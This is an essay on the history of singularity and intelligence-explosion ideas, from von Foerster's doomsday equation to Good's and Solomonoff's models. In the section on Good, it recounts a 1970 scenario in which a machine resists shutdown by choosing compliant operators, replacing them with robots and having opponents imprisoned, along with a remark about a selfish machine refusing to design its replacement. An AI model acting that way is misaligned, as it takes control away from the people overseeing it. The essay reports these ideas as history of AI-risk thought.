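In the simplest population model, the net growth rate per member stays the same however large the population gets, so growth is exponential. Biologists usually add crowding, which lowers the rate as numbers rise, so the population levels off along an S-shaped curve, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that in humans the rate might rise with numbers instead. Animals that cannot communicate well have to compete with one another, but people can form coalitions, until the whole species is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would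 then mean a better coalition, better techniques for staying alive, and faster growth per head.

They wrote this as an equation in which N is the population, t is the date, and a and k are constants to be found from the data:

dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is a curve that becomes infinite at some date, and the best fit to the 24 estimates was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Because k came out at 0.99, the curve is very close to the simple hyperbola described earlier, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The fitted curve differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent on average. Von Foerster and colleagues called the end date "doomsday" and also an "interesting singularity". Ulam had used the word "singularity" in print two years earlier, but they meant it only in the mathematical sense.

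The margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way, so the equation placed doomsday between 2021 and 2032. The figure .87 falls in mid-November. According to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which quotes a news report in *Science*, von Foerster told the New York Times that he had looked near the centre of the range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth, which was also his birthday.

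The authors claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, if each had known the equation and the population figures of the day. They did not show their calculations. They also ran the curve backwards and found that the human population would have been one about 200 billion years ago, though the highest estimate they knew for the age of the universe was 24 billion years. They presented this as a bit of fun, but it also shows that a curve can fit two thousand years of data well and still give absurd results outside that period.

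### When the curve broke

Putting dates into the equation gives the following figures for the start of each year, next to rounded values for the real population.

| Year | Equation | Real population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

The equation did better than its critics expected. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, notes that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was still larger than the equation had predicted. The historian Alan MacEachern told Alice Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the equation began to fail in about 1993.

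The growth rate, however, departed from the equation before the totals did. The equation implied that population would be growing by about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 and 2.7 per cent in 1990. The actual rate was already about 2 per cent in the 1960s, and then it started to fall. The earlier rapid growth kept population above the curve until the 1990s, so the formula looked accurate to anyone who checked only the totals for some twenty years after the trend behind it had ended. This is why some accounts date the failure to about 1970 and others to the 1990s.

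The cause was a fall in births. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, reports that women had five children on average in 1960 and now have 2.2. The population went from two billion to four in the 48 years up to 1974, and from four billion to eight in the next 48. The equal doubling times mean that growth had dropped from hyperbolic to exponential, and it has slowed further since. Demographers had objected in the 1960s that a population cannot double in less time than a pregnancy takes, and from about the spring of 2025 the formula implied a doubling time shorter than that.

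Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Alice Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation but unfair to the paper, which ends by calling for smaller families. Von Foerster and his co-authors wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control on population that would work like a thermostat, and calculated that it would have to reduce the average family to a little over two children. This is roughly what happened, though without any central control. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) notes that by the time the date arrived, many demographers were worrying about too few births.

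### Did they mean it?

The anniversary revived an old argument about whether the paper was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* had called the equations "earnest and scholarly". In October 2026 the economist Javier Birchenall, writing in *Science*, treated the paper as a failed forecast and warned against extrapolating from exceptional times.

Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that Birchenall had missed the joke. Rocha had discussed the original paper with von Foerster, a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. According to Rocha, von Foerster never expected a doomsday. He wanted to show that past data are a poor guide to a system that can adapt, and to push people to act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

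MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) and found evidence for both views. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and an early plan for the paper had humanity "choke" before the authors settled on the funnier idea that our descendants "will be squeezed to death". But he defended the article in print against its critics and, as MacEachern puts it, "never broke character". When the editors of *Science* sent him a letter they planned to publish, he wrote a withering reply, then had to revise it hurriedly when he learned that the letter was itself a joke.

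The files also contain a long letter to von Foerster from a housewife in Nova Scotia, who wrote that women would soon bring the numbers down if the law and their doctors let them choose how many children to have. He answered that he agreed completely and would use what influence he had. MacEachern rightly doesn't think this exchange settles the matter, but it fits what Rocha remembers. Most likely, the date was a joke but the worry about population was real. The model seems to lie somewhere between joke and serious claim, since its authors fitted it with proper statistics and had a serious idea about cooperation behind it, but also knew that it could not hold all the way to that date.

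### The case for a ceiling

Von Foerster had set aside the S-shaped curve, but others thought it described progress in general. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made the best-known case in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He counted journals, papers and scientists, and found that science had been doubling roughly every fifteen years for about three centuries. This was so much faster than population growth that it could not continue. Another hundredfold increase, he joked, would mean two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. Price concluded that the exponential curve was the lower half of an S and that science would soon begin to level off.

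Such an argument is difficult to make because an exponential curve and an S-curve look alike until late. On the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls below the exponential rate in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. A quantity at 1 per cent of its ceiling grows only 1 per cent more slowly than it would with no ceiling. No one could detect that difference in historical data, so a forecaster has to know the ceiling from another source. Price did know of one, since there cannot be more scientists than people. He also allowed that growth might continue in a different form, with a new curve starting as the old one flattened.

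The molecular biologist Gunther Stent started from Henry Adams's ideas and went further in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). Stent accepted that progress feeds on itself and so accelerates. If progress also has a limit, he argued, it will be fastest shortly before reaching that limit, so rapid progress is no evidence that progress will last. Some sciences have a bounded subject, such as geography, which will not keep finding new continents, and Stent thought much of biology was in a similar position. He also expected comfort and security to weaken people's desire to strive.

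Stent's point about speed is good and applies to any argument that simply extends a steepening curve, but it doesn't show that a limit is near. For that, he relied on his judgement of how much was left to discover, and scientists have often been wrong about this. World population is the clearest example in favour of a ceiling, with Hart citing estimates that it will peak at 10.3 billion towards the end of the century. But population growth is levelling off because people started having fewer children long before they ran out of room, so it is little evidence about whether knowledge or wealth must level off too.

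### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, the economist who had disputed Vinge's timing, proposed a history that accelerates without heading for infinity. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, which he circulated in 1998 and revised in 2000, Hanson found that three exponential curves, one each for hunting, farming and industry, fitted estimates of total world production over two million years well. The economy doubles at a steady pace within each mode, and each of the two changes of mode made growth about a hundred times faster. The change to farming was sharp because farming largely replaced hunting. Industry worked alongside farming, which made the second change smoother.

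Hanson then asked what would happen if there were a third change like the first two. Each earlier mode had multiplied world production by a few hundred before the next took over. That is about eight doublings, which would take 120 years at the modern rate of one every fifteen years. The industrial mode would therefore be nearing its end. If growth then sped up a hundredfold, the doubling time would fall from fifteen years to about eight weeks. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short message announcing the work, Hanson (1998) suggested that a new mode might arrive within about fifty years, with a doubling time of between one month and four years.

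A world economy that doubled every two months would change almost beyond recognition, but nothing in it would ever become infinite. Over a long enough period, a series of ever steeper exponentials looks much like a hyperbola, but the two predict different near futures. If growth is hyperbolic, it should already be speeding up as the economy gets larger, which is how Open Philanthropy describes the long-run average. Hanson's model allows growth to stay steady for a century, as it more or less has, and then jump.

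Hanson claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode, and even that may be too strong, because he was predicting a third transition from just two. The figures for early periods are also very rough. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one researcher with a model of his own conceded that the data are so bad that fancy mathematics may add little to a verbal debate. He also pointed out that any curve, even the Manhattan skyline, will fit the data if a forecaster attributes every mismatch to random error.

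Human population growth may be too slow to drive such a jump. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that population growth tends to fall in very rich societies, and that people could not double their numbers much faster than every ten or twenty years without a radical change in fertility. This limit, like Price's ceiling on the number of scientists, depends on people doing the work, and might not apply if machine intelligence could replace them.

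## What did von Neumann actually say?

Nobody knows John von Neumann's exact words. The earliest known use of "singularity" for technical progress is in a sentence Stanislaw Ulam wrote after von Neumann's death, paraphrasing a conversation with him. Ulam did not date the conversation or make clear who used the word. In von Neumann's own published essay on technology, progress accelerates towards a crisis but doesn't produce minds greater than human ones. He also had a theory of machines that build more complex machines, but no evidence connects it with the conversation.

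### One sentence in an obituary

Von Neumann was a Hungarian-born mathematician who founded much of game theory, shaped the design of the electronic computer and worked on the atomic bomb. He died on 8 February 1957. The American Mathematical Society asked Ulam, a friend of 25 years, for a memoir and printed it in May 1958. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958) describes a conversation with him about how technology was advancing faster and faster and altering the way people live. This, Ulam wrote, "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

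The sentence comes in a page of reminiscences about von Neumann's conversation. Just before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that civilization might come to value abstract science less, and quotes him as saying that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". Ulam put quotation marks around that remark but not around the sentence about the singularity, so he was presumably paraphrasing there. He also wrote "gives", in the present tense, so the part about a singularity could be his own comment on what they had discussed. Since the sentence directly follows a remark about what people care about, "human affairs, as we know them" may well refer to the pursuits of civilized life rather than the survival of the species.

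Ulam wrote the sentence within eleven months of von Neumann's death. The letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), now in the archives of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, include a draft that Ulam sent to the Institute's director, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, on 30 December 1957. Ulam said that he had written it in haste and asked what to omit or add. The draft already contains the sentence exactly as it was printed. Oppenheimer replied on 9 January that he "would not change a word". Ulam did change some wording elsewhere, such as Princeton's "greatest concentration of brains", which became "one of the greatest concentrations", but he left the singularity sentence alone. He was therefore content with it, but we can't tell from this how closely it followed what von Neumann had said.

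Later writers have often left Ulam out. *The Singularity Warfare* (2025) cites him but quotes the sentence as something von Neumann "had remarked". Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, corrects an article that listed it as von Neumann's own and dated it 1958, the year after he died. Computerwoche's *QuickStudy* dates the conversation itself to 1958. Lara and colleagues credit von Neumann with the first use and date the report to 1957. Eden, in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), wrote that von Neumann "forecasted the arrival" of the singularity, although Ulam had mentioned only the appearance of approaching one. Walsh, however, credits the words to Ulam.

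These mistakes can affect how people interpret the sentence. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho used an altered version from Kurzweil. He supposed that von Neumann was gloomy because he was dying and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, and he complained that the phrasing was too dramatic. But the conversation could have taken place years before the illness, and the phrasing may be Ulam's.

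### What makes a singularity essential

"Essential singularity" is a term in complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. A complex number has the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, and mathematicians picture it as a point on a plane. A variable can therefore approach a point from any direction, not just from the left or right.

A function can be smooth everywhere around a point but not at the point itself. Sometimes assigning it a value there is enough to fix this. For example, sin(z)/z gives 0/0 at zero, but the value 1 fills the gap. If the function instead grows without limit as z approaches the point from every direction, as 1/z does at zero, the point is called a pole. If the point is neither a fillable gap nor a pole, it is called an essential singularity.

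The standard example is exp(1/z), or e (about 2.718) raised to the power 1/z. Its behaviour near zero depends on the direction from which z approaches it.

| Approach to zero | Value at distance 0.1 | Value at distance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| From the right | 22,026 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |
| From the left | 0.000045 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| From above | −0.84 + 0.54i | 0.86 + 0.51i |

As z approaches zero from above, the value circles the origin at a distance of 1, faster and faster. However small a circle you draw around zero, the function takes every value except 0 infinitely many times inside it. For instance, it equals 5 whenever 1/z is 1.609 + 6.283ki for a whole number k, and larger values of k give points closer to zero.

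Hyperbolic growth, such as the curve 1/(1 − t), ends in a pole. A function behaves predictably near a pole, because its magnitude grows without bound, but near an essential singularity it has no limit, finite or infinite. If Ulam used "essential singularity" in its technical sense, he was comparing history with something less orderly than runaway growth.

### Continuing a pattern

A page later, Ulam used another term from complex analysis when he wrote that von Neumann's detailed knowledge of history had shaped his views of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where its values are first known.

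For example, the series 1 + z + z² + z³ + … adds up to 1/(1 − z) when z lies between −1 and 1. At z = −1.5 the terms keep growing, so the series has no sum. But from the function's values near −0.5, a mathematician can write a new series centred on that point, which works out to a distance of 1.5. At z = −1.5 the new series adds up to 0.4, matching 1/(1 − z). Repeating the step extends the function further. Along any route there is only one smooth way to extend it, because its values in a small region determine the rest. Each series works only up to the distance of the nearest singularity, here the pole at z = 1.

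This makes Ulam's metaphor apt. Someone who knows the past well enough might extend its pattern into the future, and Ulam testified that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity extremely likely, and was wrong. A singularity is a point where such a series stops working. On this reading, human affairs "could not continue" because nobody could extend their pattern past that point. Ulam's sentence would then contain both the horizon claim and the acceleration claim.

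This is only an interpretation. Ulam doesn't connect the two passages, and "essential" can just mean "fundamental". The similarity between "continue" and "continuation" is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ulam's draft had "analytic prolongation", another name for the same method. But he was writing for mathematicians, who would have recognised both terms, and Donoho also thought "could not continue" came from complex analysis.

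The mathematics also doesn't fit perfectly. An isolated essential singularity doesn't stop analytic continuation, because you can go around it in the complex plane, and exp(1/z) has ordinary values on both sides of zero. But history moves only forward along a line, and on a line the comparison works well. As you approach zero from the left, the function falls smoothly towards 0, and you would not guess from those values that it is astronomically large just past zero.

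### "Can We Survive Technology?"

In June 1955 Fortune magazine published von Neumann's essay *Can We Survive Technology?* in a series about America in 1980. According to The Free Press, the series was called "The Fabulous Future" and his essay stood out from the rest. Von Neumann agreed that technology was accelerating towards a limit, but by that he meant the size of the earth.

Von Neumann argued that faster technology had mostly let people operate over larger areas rather than finish things faster, because human reactions and habits set the pace. He said industrial societies had relieved their tensions since the eighteenth century by spreading out, and were now running out of room. Nuclear weapons had made every country too small to be safe. Within a few decades, he thought, energy might be as free as air and governments might control the climate. Climate control would entangle nations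 more thoroughly than the threat of war had, and give them new ways to attack one another.

Von Neumann came close to the horizon claim here. He wrote that "nobody can say" when or how the crisis would end. He thought experience showed that the political and social effects of new technology are "not a priori predictable" and that most early guesses about them are wrong. He was more confident about the technology itself, and expected scientists would soon know enough about the atmosphere to predict the effects of interfering with it.

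He also expected people to carry on. He argued that a ban on dangerous technologies would fail because useful and harmful techniques are too closely linked. "For progress there is no cure", he wrote, and the only safety lay in good day-to-day judgement. Mankind had passed similar tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through". This is hard to reconcile with the statement in Ulam's sentence that human affairs could not continue, unless "as we know them" is the key qualification.

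Computers play a small part in the essay, as devices for calculation, accounting, planning and factory control. In a talk on defence from about the same time, von Neumann said computers' total capacity had nearly doubled every year since 1945, which amounts to a thousandfold increase in ten years. He called this growth astounding, then moved on to ballistics.

### Machines that build more complex machines

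His work on automata, self-operating systems such as computers and living things, comes closer to the explosion claim. It started from the puzzle of how organisms can reproduce, and how simple ones have given rise to complicated ones. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of it as well, so each generation should be simpler than the last.

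In 1948 von Neumann described a solution in a lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He imagined a reservoir full of spare parts, of about a dozen kinds, and a machine assembled from them as follows:

1. Unit A builds whatever its instructions describe.
2. Unit B copies the instructions.
3. Unit C controls the other two. It has A build the new machine, has B copy the instructions, puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.
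4. The whole machine receives instructions that describe A, B and C, and it then builds a complete copy of itself.

The machine follows its instructions once and copies them once. The instructions therefore don't have to contain a description of themselves, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* dates his fuller account to five lectures in Illinois in 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He suggested there that machines with too few parts can build only simpler machines, and guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts. Above this "critical size", construction "can become explosive", and each automaton can produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". The image may come from the critical mass of uranium, since he had helped design the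 atomic bomb.

This partly resembles the intelligence explosion Good described sixteen years later. In the 1948 scheme, a machine can build something more complicated than itself only because it has received longer instructions. Someone has to write them, or they have to arise through random changes, most of which von Neumann expected to be fatal. Taylor and Dorin, in *From Idea to Reality*, explain that he wanted machines whose descendants could evolve to perform more complex tasks. As with Alfred Marshall's machine, the descendants may improve, but no machine designs a better one, so the process has no particular reason to speed up.

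Von Neumann thought existing machines were far from rivalling the brain. The largest computer of the time had about 20,000 vacuum tubes, while the brain has about ten billion nerve cells. After allowing for the greater speed of the tubes, he put the brain ahead by a factor of about 200, and he thought this figure understated the brain's lead. He said engineers might be near the limit of what they could build without a new theory of information, but warned that such statements can sound "awfully ridiculous 5 years later".

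### Did he mean superhuman minds?

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Ulam's sentence and wrote that von Neumann appeared to be "still thinking of normal progress". Vinge considered the creation of minds greater than human ones the essential cause of a singularity. In a 2001 interview, he said that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing" as his own, although he believed that they both expected an unknowable future.

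Most of the evidence supports Vinge. Ulam's sentence mentions technology and ways of life but not intelligence, and the 1955 essay is about energy, weapons, climate and the size of the earth. Elsewhere in the obituary, Ulam reports that von Neumann expected nuclear energy to change society more profoundly than any earlier technological discovery. The best evidence against Vinge is the 1949 lectures, which show that von Neumann had already thought about machines producing more capable machines. He could have raised the subject with Ulam, but in the lectures he had presented it as a problem about logic and living things, not as a forecast.

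Vinge is therefore probably right that the conversation was about ordinary progress. He is less careful in saying that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", since the word may have been Ulam's.

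## How did the argument for an intelligence explosion take shape?

In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, I. J. Good first used the word "explosion" for machines that design better machines. His 1965 paper gave the argument its best-known form. Alan Turing had come close in a radio talk in about 1951, though his machines surpass people by learning and don't design successors. Good asserted that the process would keep accelerating but never showed why each round should come faster than the last. Ray Solomonoff supplied a reason in 1985, with two equations under which a community of scientists, some of them artificial, grows to infinite size within a few years.

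### Turing's radio talk

Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) was a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC programme made in Manchester. Each week a guest gave a talk and a panel discussed it. Max Newman, the mathematician who had recruited Turing to the University of Manchester, was a regular panellist.

Turing thought that once machines had begun to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and referred his listeners to Butler's *Erewhon*. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous machines, quotes both remarks.

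Turing's talk contains only the first of the three steps in the explosion claim, that machines surpass their makers. His machines get cleverer because they learn from experience, never die and can sharpen their wits by talking to one another. These advantages could let them go on improving, but give no particular reason why they would improve faster each year. Turing said that machines would overtake their makers quickly, but he didn't describe a cycle that would cause this.

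### Good's lecture at IBM

Good had been Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre. The filmmaker James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the two men talked about intelligent machines there and played chess together. In 1951, the year of Turing's talk, Good reviewed a book on calculating machines by Douglas Hartree. He cited this review when he wrote about the intelligence explosion in 1962 and 1965, so he evidently thought it contained an early form of the idea.

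The word "explosion" appears in Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the text of the IBM lecture. Most of it concerns the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was trying to train to recognise shapes. Near the end, Good supposed that someone had built a good enough machine for perhaps $100 million. People could then set it to designing a better one, and "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He predicted that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. He thought the result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

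Barrat dates the idea to talks that Good gave in 1962 and connects it with the Cuban missile crisis and President Kennedy's assassination, but the lecture came years before either event.

Good also thought that the change would be sudden. He guessed that no artificial brain would be much use until it was near a "critical size", so the world would go quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He therefore wanted researchers to keep simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. This is an early argument about the speed of the change and how to respond to it, but its premise has held up poorly, since neural networks were recognising handwriting and helping banks to approve credit long before any of them approached a human mind.

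Elsewhere in the lecture, Good defined learning in a way that would have suited his argument. An organisation learns if it uses experience to improve its procedure for reaching some aim. The method of improving the procedure is itself a procedure, which the organisation can also improve, and so on at each higher level. A machine that learned in this way would improve its own ability to improve, which an accelerating cycle requires. Good used the idea only to speculate about the layers of the human cortex.

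### From a lizard to Newton

Good's next version of the argument was *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), a chapter in a book of scientific speculations that he helped edit. It gives the best account of why he expected machines to pass the human level soon after reaching it.

He began by observing that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby might then cost many times as much, but "the baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than an ordinary baby. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

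The argument assumes that the steps evolution took quickly are easy for an engineer. That is plausible for the step from an average person to Newton, since both have the same kind of brain. The assumption gives less reason to expect that going beyond Newton would be easy, because evolution has not taken that step.

Good wrote that there would now be an "explosive development in science", and explained in a note that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever happened in any science. This modest definition doesn't require infinite growth, and it describes the growth of science, whereas in 1965 he wrote of an explosion of intelligence.

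He also considered that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He wanted only one such machine in the end, under United Nations control. If America and Russia each built one, he suggested, the two machines could meet at a summit conference and decide to join together.

### The argument of 1965

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compressed the argument into a few sentences, which can be set out as follows:

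1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.
5. Human intelligence would be left far behind.

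The argument depends on whether people can build a machine that far surpasses human intelligence, whether it can improve on its own design, and whether the improvements continue. Nobody is likely to dispute the premise that designing machines takes intellect. The conclusion about human intelligence adds little, because a machine that fits the definition already far surpasses it.

Good based his claim that people could build an ultraintelligent machine on cost. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since "it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would not be worth the money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the price. He gave no calculation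 for this figure, and the closest his earlier work comes to justifying it is the lizard and the baby.

The step to a better design is weaker than it looks. By definition, the machine is a better designer than any single person, but it takes many people to build such a machine. Suppose the first one took ten thousand engineers thirty years. A machine that worked ten times as well as the best of them would need thirty thousand years to repeat the job on its own. To finish much sooner, it would have to be far better than that, or there would have to be many copies of it. Good's machine may be capable enough, since he defined it as one that can "far surpass" any person, but he didn't specify by how much.

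Good gave no argument for the runaway itself and only asserted that it would "unquestionably" follow. Walsh's series of machines meets every condition Good stated before that word, since each machine designs a better one, yet the series never reaches 200.

Good thought it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction. In 1964, the year Good finished revising the paper, the Polish science fiction writer Stanisław Lem published *Summa Technologiae*, a long non-fiction book about the future of technology. Lem expected science to outgrow the supply of scientists. He discussed machines that would amplify human intelligence, and a way of "breeding" knowledge automatically, in which theories would compete as organisms do. He was less interested in an intelligence explosion than in what happens to a society that relies on answers it cannot check.

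### The theory of the brain

The programmer jefftk (2026) writes in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that he had only seen people cite Good's paper for one paragraph. That paragraph comes from a four-page section. About forty of the other pages concern communication, memory and meaning, because Good believed that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the brain or of thought.

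Good started from the work of psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that neurons which are active together strengthen their connections until they form a "cell assembly" that fires as a group. An assembly corresponds roughly to a conscious idea. Good added subassemblies, smaller groups that can be active without our noticing. When you half-notice some of a cow's qualities, each activates a few subassemblies, and together these may activate the assembly for "cow". You can therefore recognise a cow from quite different clues on different days.

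On this theory, the meaning of a sentence is the set of subassemblies that it leaves active, and the purpose of meaning is to save space. Good supposed that a person could express each idea in a hundred different sentences. To link two ideas by their wording, the brain would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 connections between sentences, but to link them by their meaning it would need only one. This would explain why people remember the meaning of what they read for much longer than the wording.

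The builders would therefore not have to work out a theory of meaning first. A large enough artificial neural network could learn meanings as a child does, through reward and punishment. Good expected the machine to be "ultraparallel", with millions of parts working at once, and to handle language very well. He thought tiny radio transmitters might connect its artificial neurons.

These guesses about method have held up well as of 2026. The leading AI systems are large neural networks that run on highly parallel hardware, learn partly from rewards, and write fluent prose. The radio transmitters were not adopted. People still lack a much better understanding of the brain, as Williams (2026) points out in *Musing On AI From 1964*, but the builders did not need one. Good had allowed for this in 1959, when he said it might be possible to copy the brain's structure without understanding it.

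His dates were too early. In the IBM lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for the whole development. By 1965 he would say only that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He also expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, but commercial processors first reached that speed in 2000.

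jefftk finds the famous paragraph increasingly relevant all the same, because AI has begun to automate AI research and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027. His response was to join a protest against it.

### Survival or extinction

Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He gave little argument for this claim. He wrote that the machines might solve the problems created by "microbes and men", and would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. jefftk thinks Good feared that people would otherwise kill themselves off.

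Good tried to estimate the benefit in money. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at £100,000 million or more to the world, and Good thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". On those figures, spending £100 million on trying to build one would break even if the chance of success were one in a billion. But Good added that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. If the machine could be worth minus a megakeynes, the same arithmetic would justify spending as much to prevent it.

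Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had argued since the 1970s that artificial intelligence mainly lacked computing power, later gave a fuller argument for hurrying in a 1988 book quoted by lukeprog. He conceded that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but he thought something else, such as a virus or an asteroid, would eventually destroy us anyway. He argued that larger disasters are rarer, so a culture that grows fast enough has "a finite chance of surviving forever".

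The mathematics is sound. If the risk of destruction stays at 1 per cent a century, the chance of lasting a thousand centuries is about one in 23,000. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every century, the chance of lasting for ever is about 98 per cent. But the argument does not support Good's opening sentence, because Moravec was concerned with the survival of a culture, which might consist of machines. The argument also leaves out the risk from building the machines, which could easily be larger than the risks they remove.

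Good wrote that people would never have to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat notes that later writers often drop this condition. The condition is circular, because only a machine that was already under control could be trusted to explain honestly how to control it. Good's later thinking had a similar problem. In 1982 he suggested that people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems of making a machine ethical.

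Good did see that the machine would be hard to control. In a 1970 paper, which lukeprog quotes at length, he rejected the idea that people could simply switch off the power. He argued that the machine could recommend its own operators, picking well-paid older men unworried about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed and eventually imprisoned. Good called for an association to study the dangers and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. Vinge later complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his argument. That criticism seems fairer of Good's 1965 paper than of the 1970 one.

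In 1998 the Computer Society of the IEEE, an engineers' association, gave Good an award and asked him for a biography. In it, he recalled writing the opening sentence of the 1965 paper "during the Cold War" and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over and wrote of himself, in the third person, "He thinks we are lemmings." Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, but his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave a copy to Barrat.

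Good had mentioned extermination in his first statement of the idea, so his 1998 position was less of a U-turn than Barrat suggests. His view of politics had changed. In 1962 he imagined the American and Russian machines merging at a summit, but in 1998 he thought that rivalry between countries would prevent anyone from holding back. Others had reached that view long before. Maxwell Cade, a British writer also quoted by lukeprog, argued in 1966 that any nation with such a machine would have to let it make major decisions or lose the benefit of it, and that its rivals would then have to do the same.

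### Solomonoff's infinity point

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) set out a series of milestones. The most important was a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take 1 to 50 years. A machine with roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and computer science would follow perhaps a decade later. He then asked what would happen once such machines joined the people who were making computers cheaper.

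He used the following quantities:

- c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and starts at 1.
- x is the amount of computing power that a dollar buys, and also starts at 1.
- R is the rate of spending on artificial scientists. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.
- A is a constant that sets the pace of progress in hardware.

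Two assumptions connect them. Spending adds machines to the community, and it adds more of them as computing gets cheaper:

dc/dt = R × x

Progress in hardware is proportional to the number of scientists working on it:

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

In 1985 the cost of computing was halving about every four years. For a community of size 1 to keep up this pace, A must be (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. A community of size 2 would halve the cost in two years.

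The second equation is the same as dx/dt = A × c × x. Dividing it by the first gives dx/dc = A × c/R, so x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Putting this value of x back into the first equation leaves an equation for the community alone:

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The c² makes growth hyperbolic, as in the curve 1/(1 − t), so c becomes infinite at a finite time for any spending above zero. Solomonoff gave this time as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1, and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Solving the equation exactly gives slightly lower figures of 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. Cutting the budget to a hundredth therefore delays the infinity by only about seventeen years.

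To estimate dates, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million after forty years. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make R equal to 0.1. This put the starting point in about 2025 and the "infinity point" in about 2036, provided that researchers had by then worked out how to program the machines.

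Most of the growth happens at the end. With R at 0.1, the community is 1.9 times its original size after five years and 11.6 times after ten. It reaches 100 times its original size about six weeks before the model reaches infinity. By then, a dollar buys about 8,700 times as much computing as at the start. At the old pace, computing per dollar would have improved only sevenfold in eleven years.

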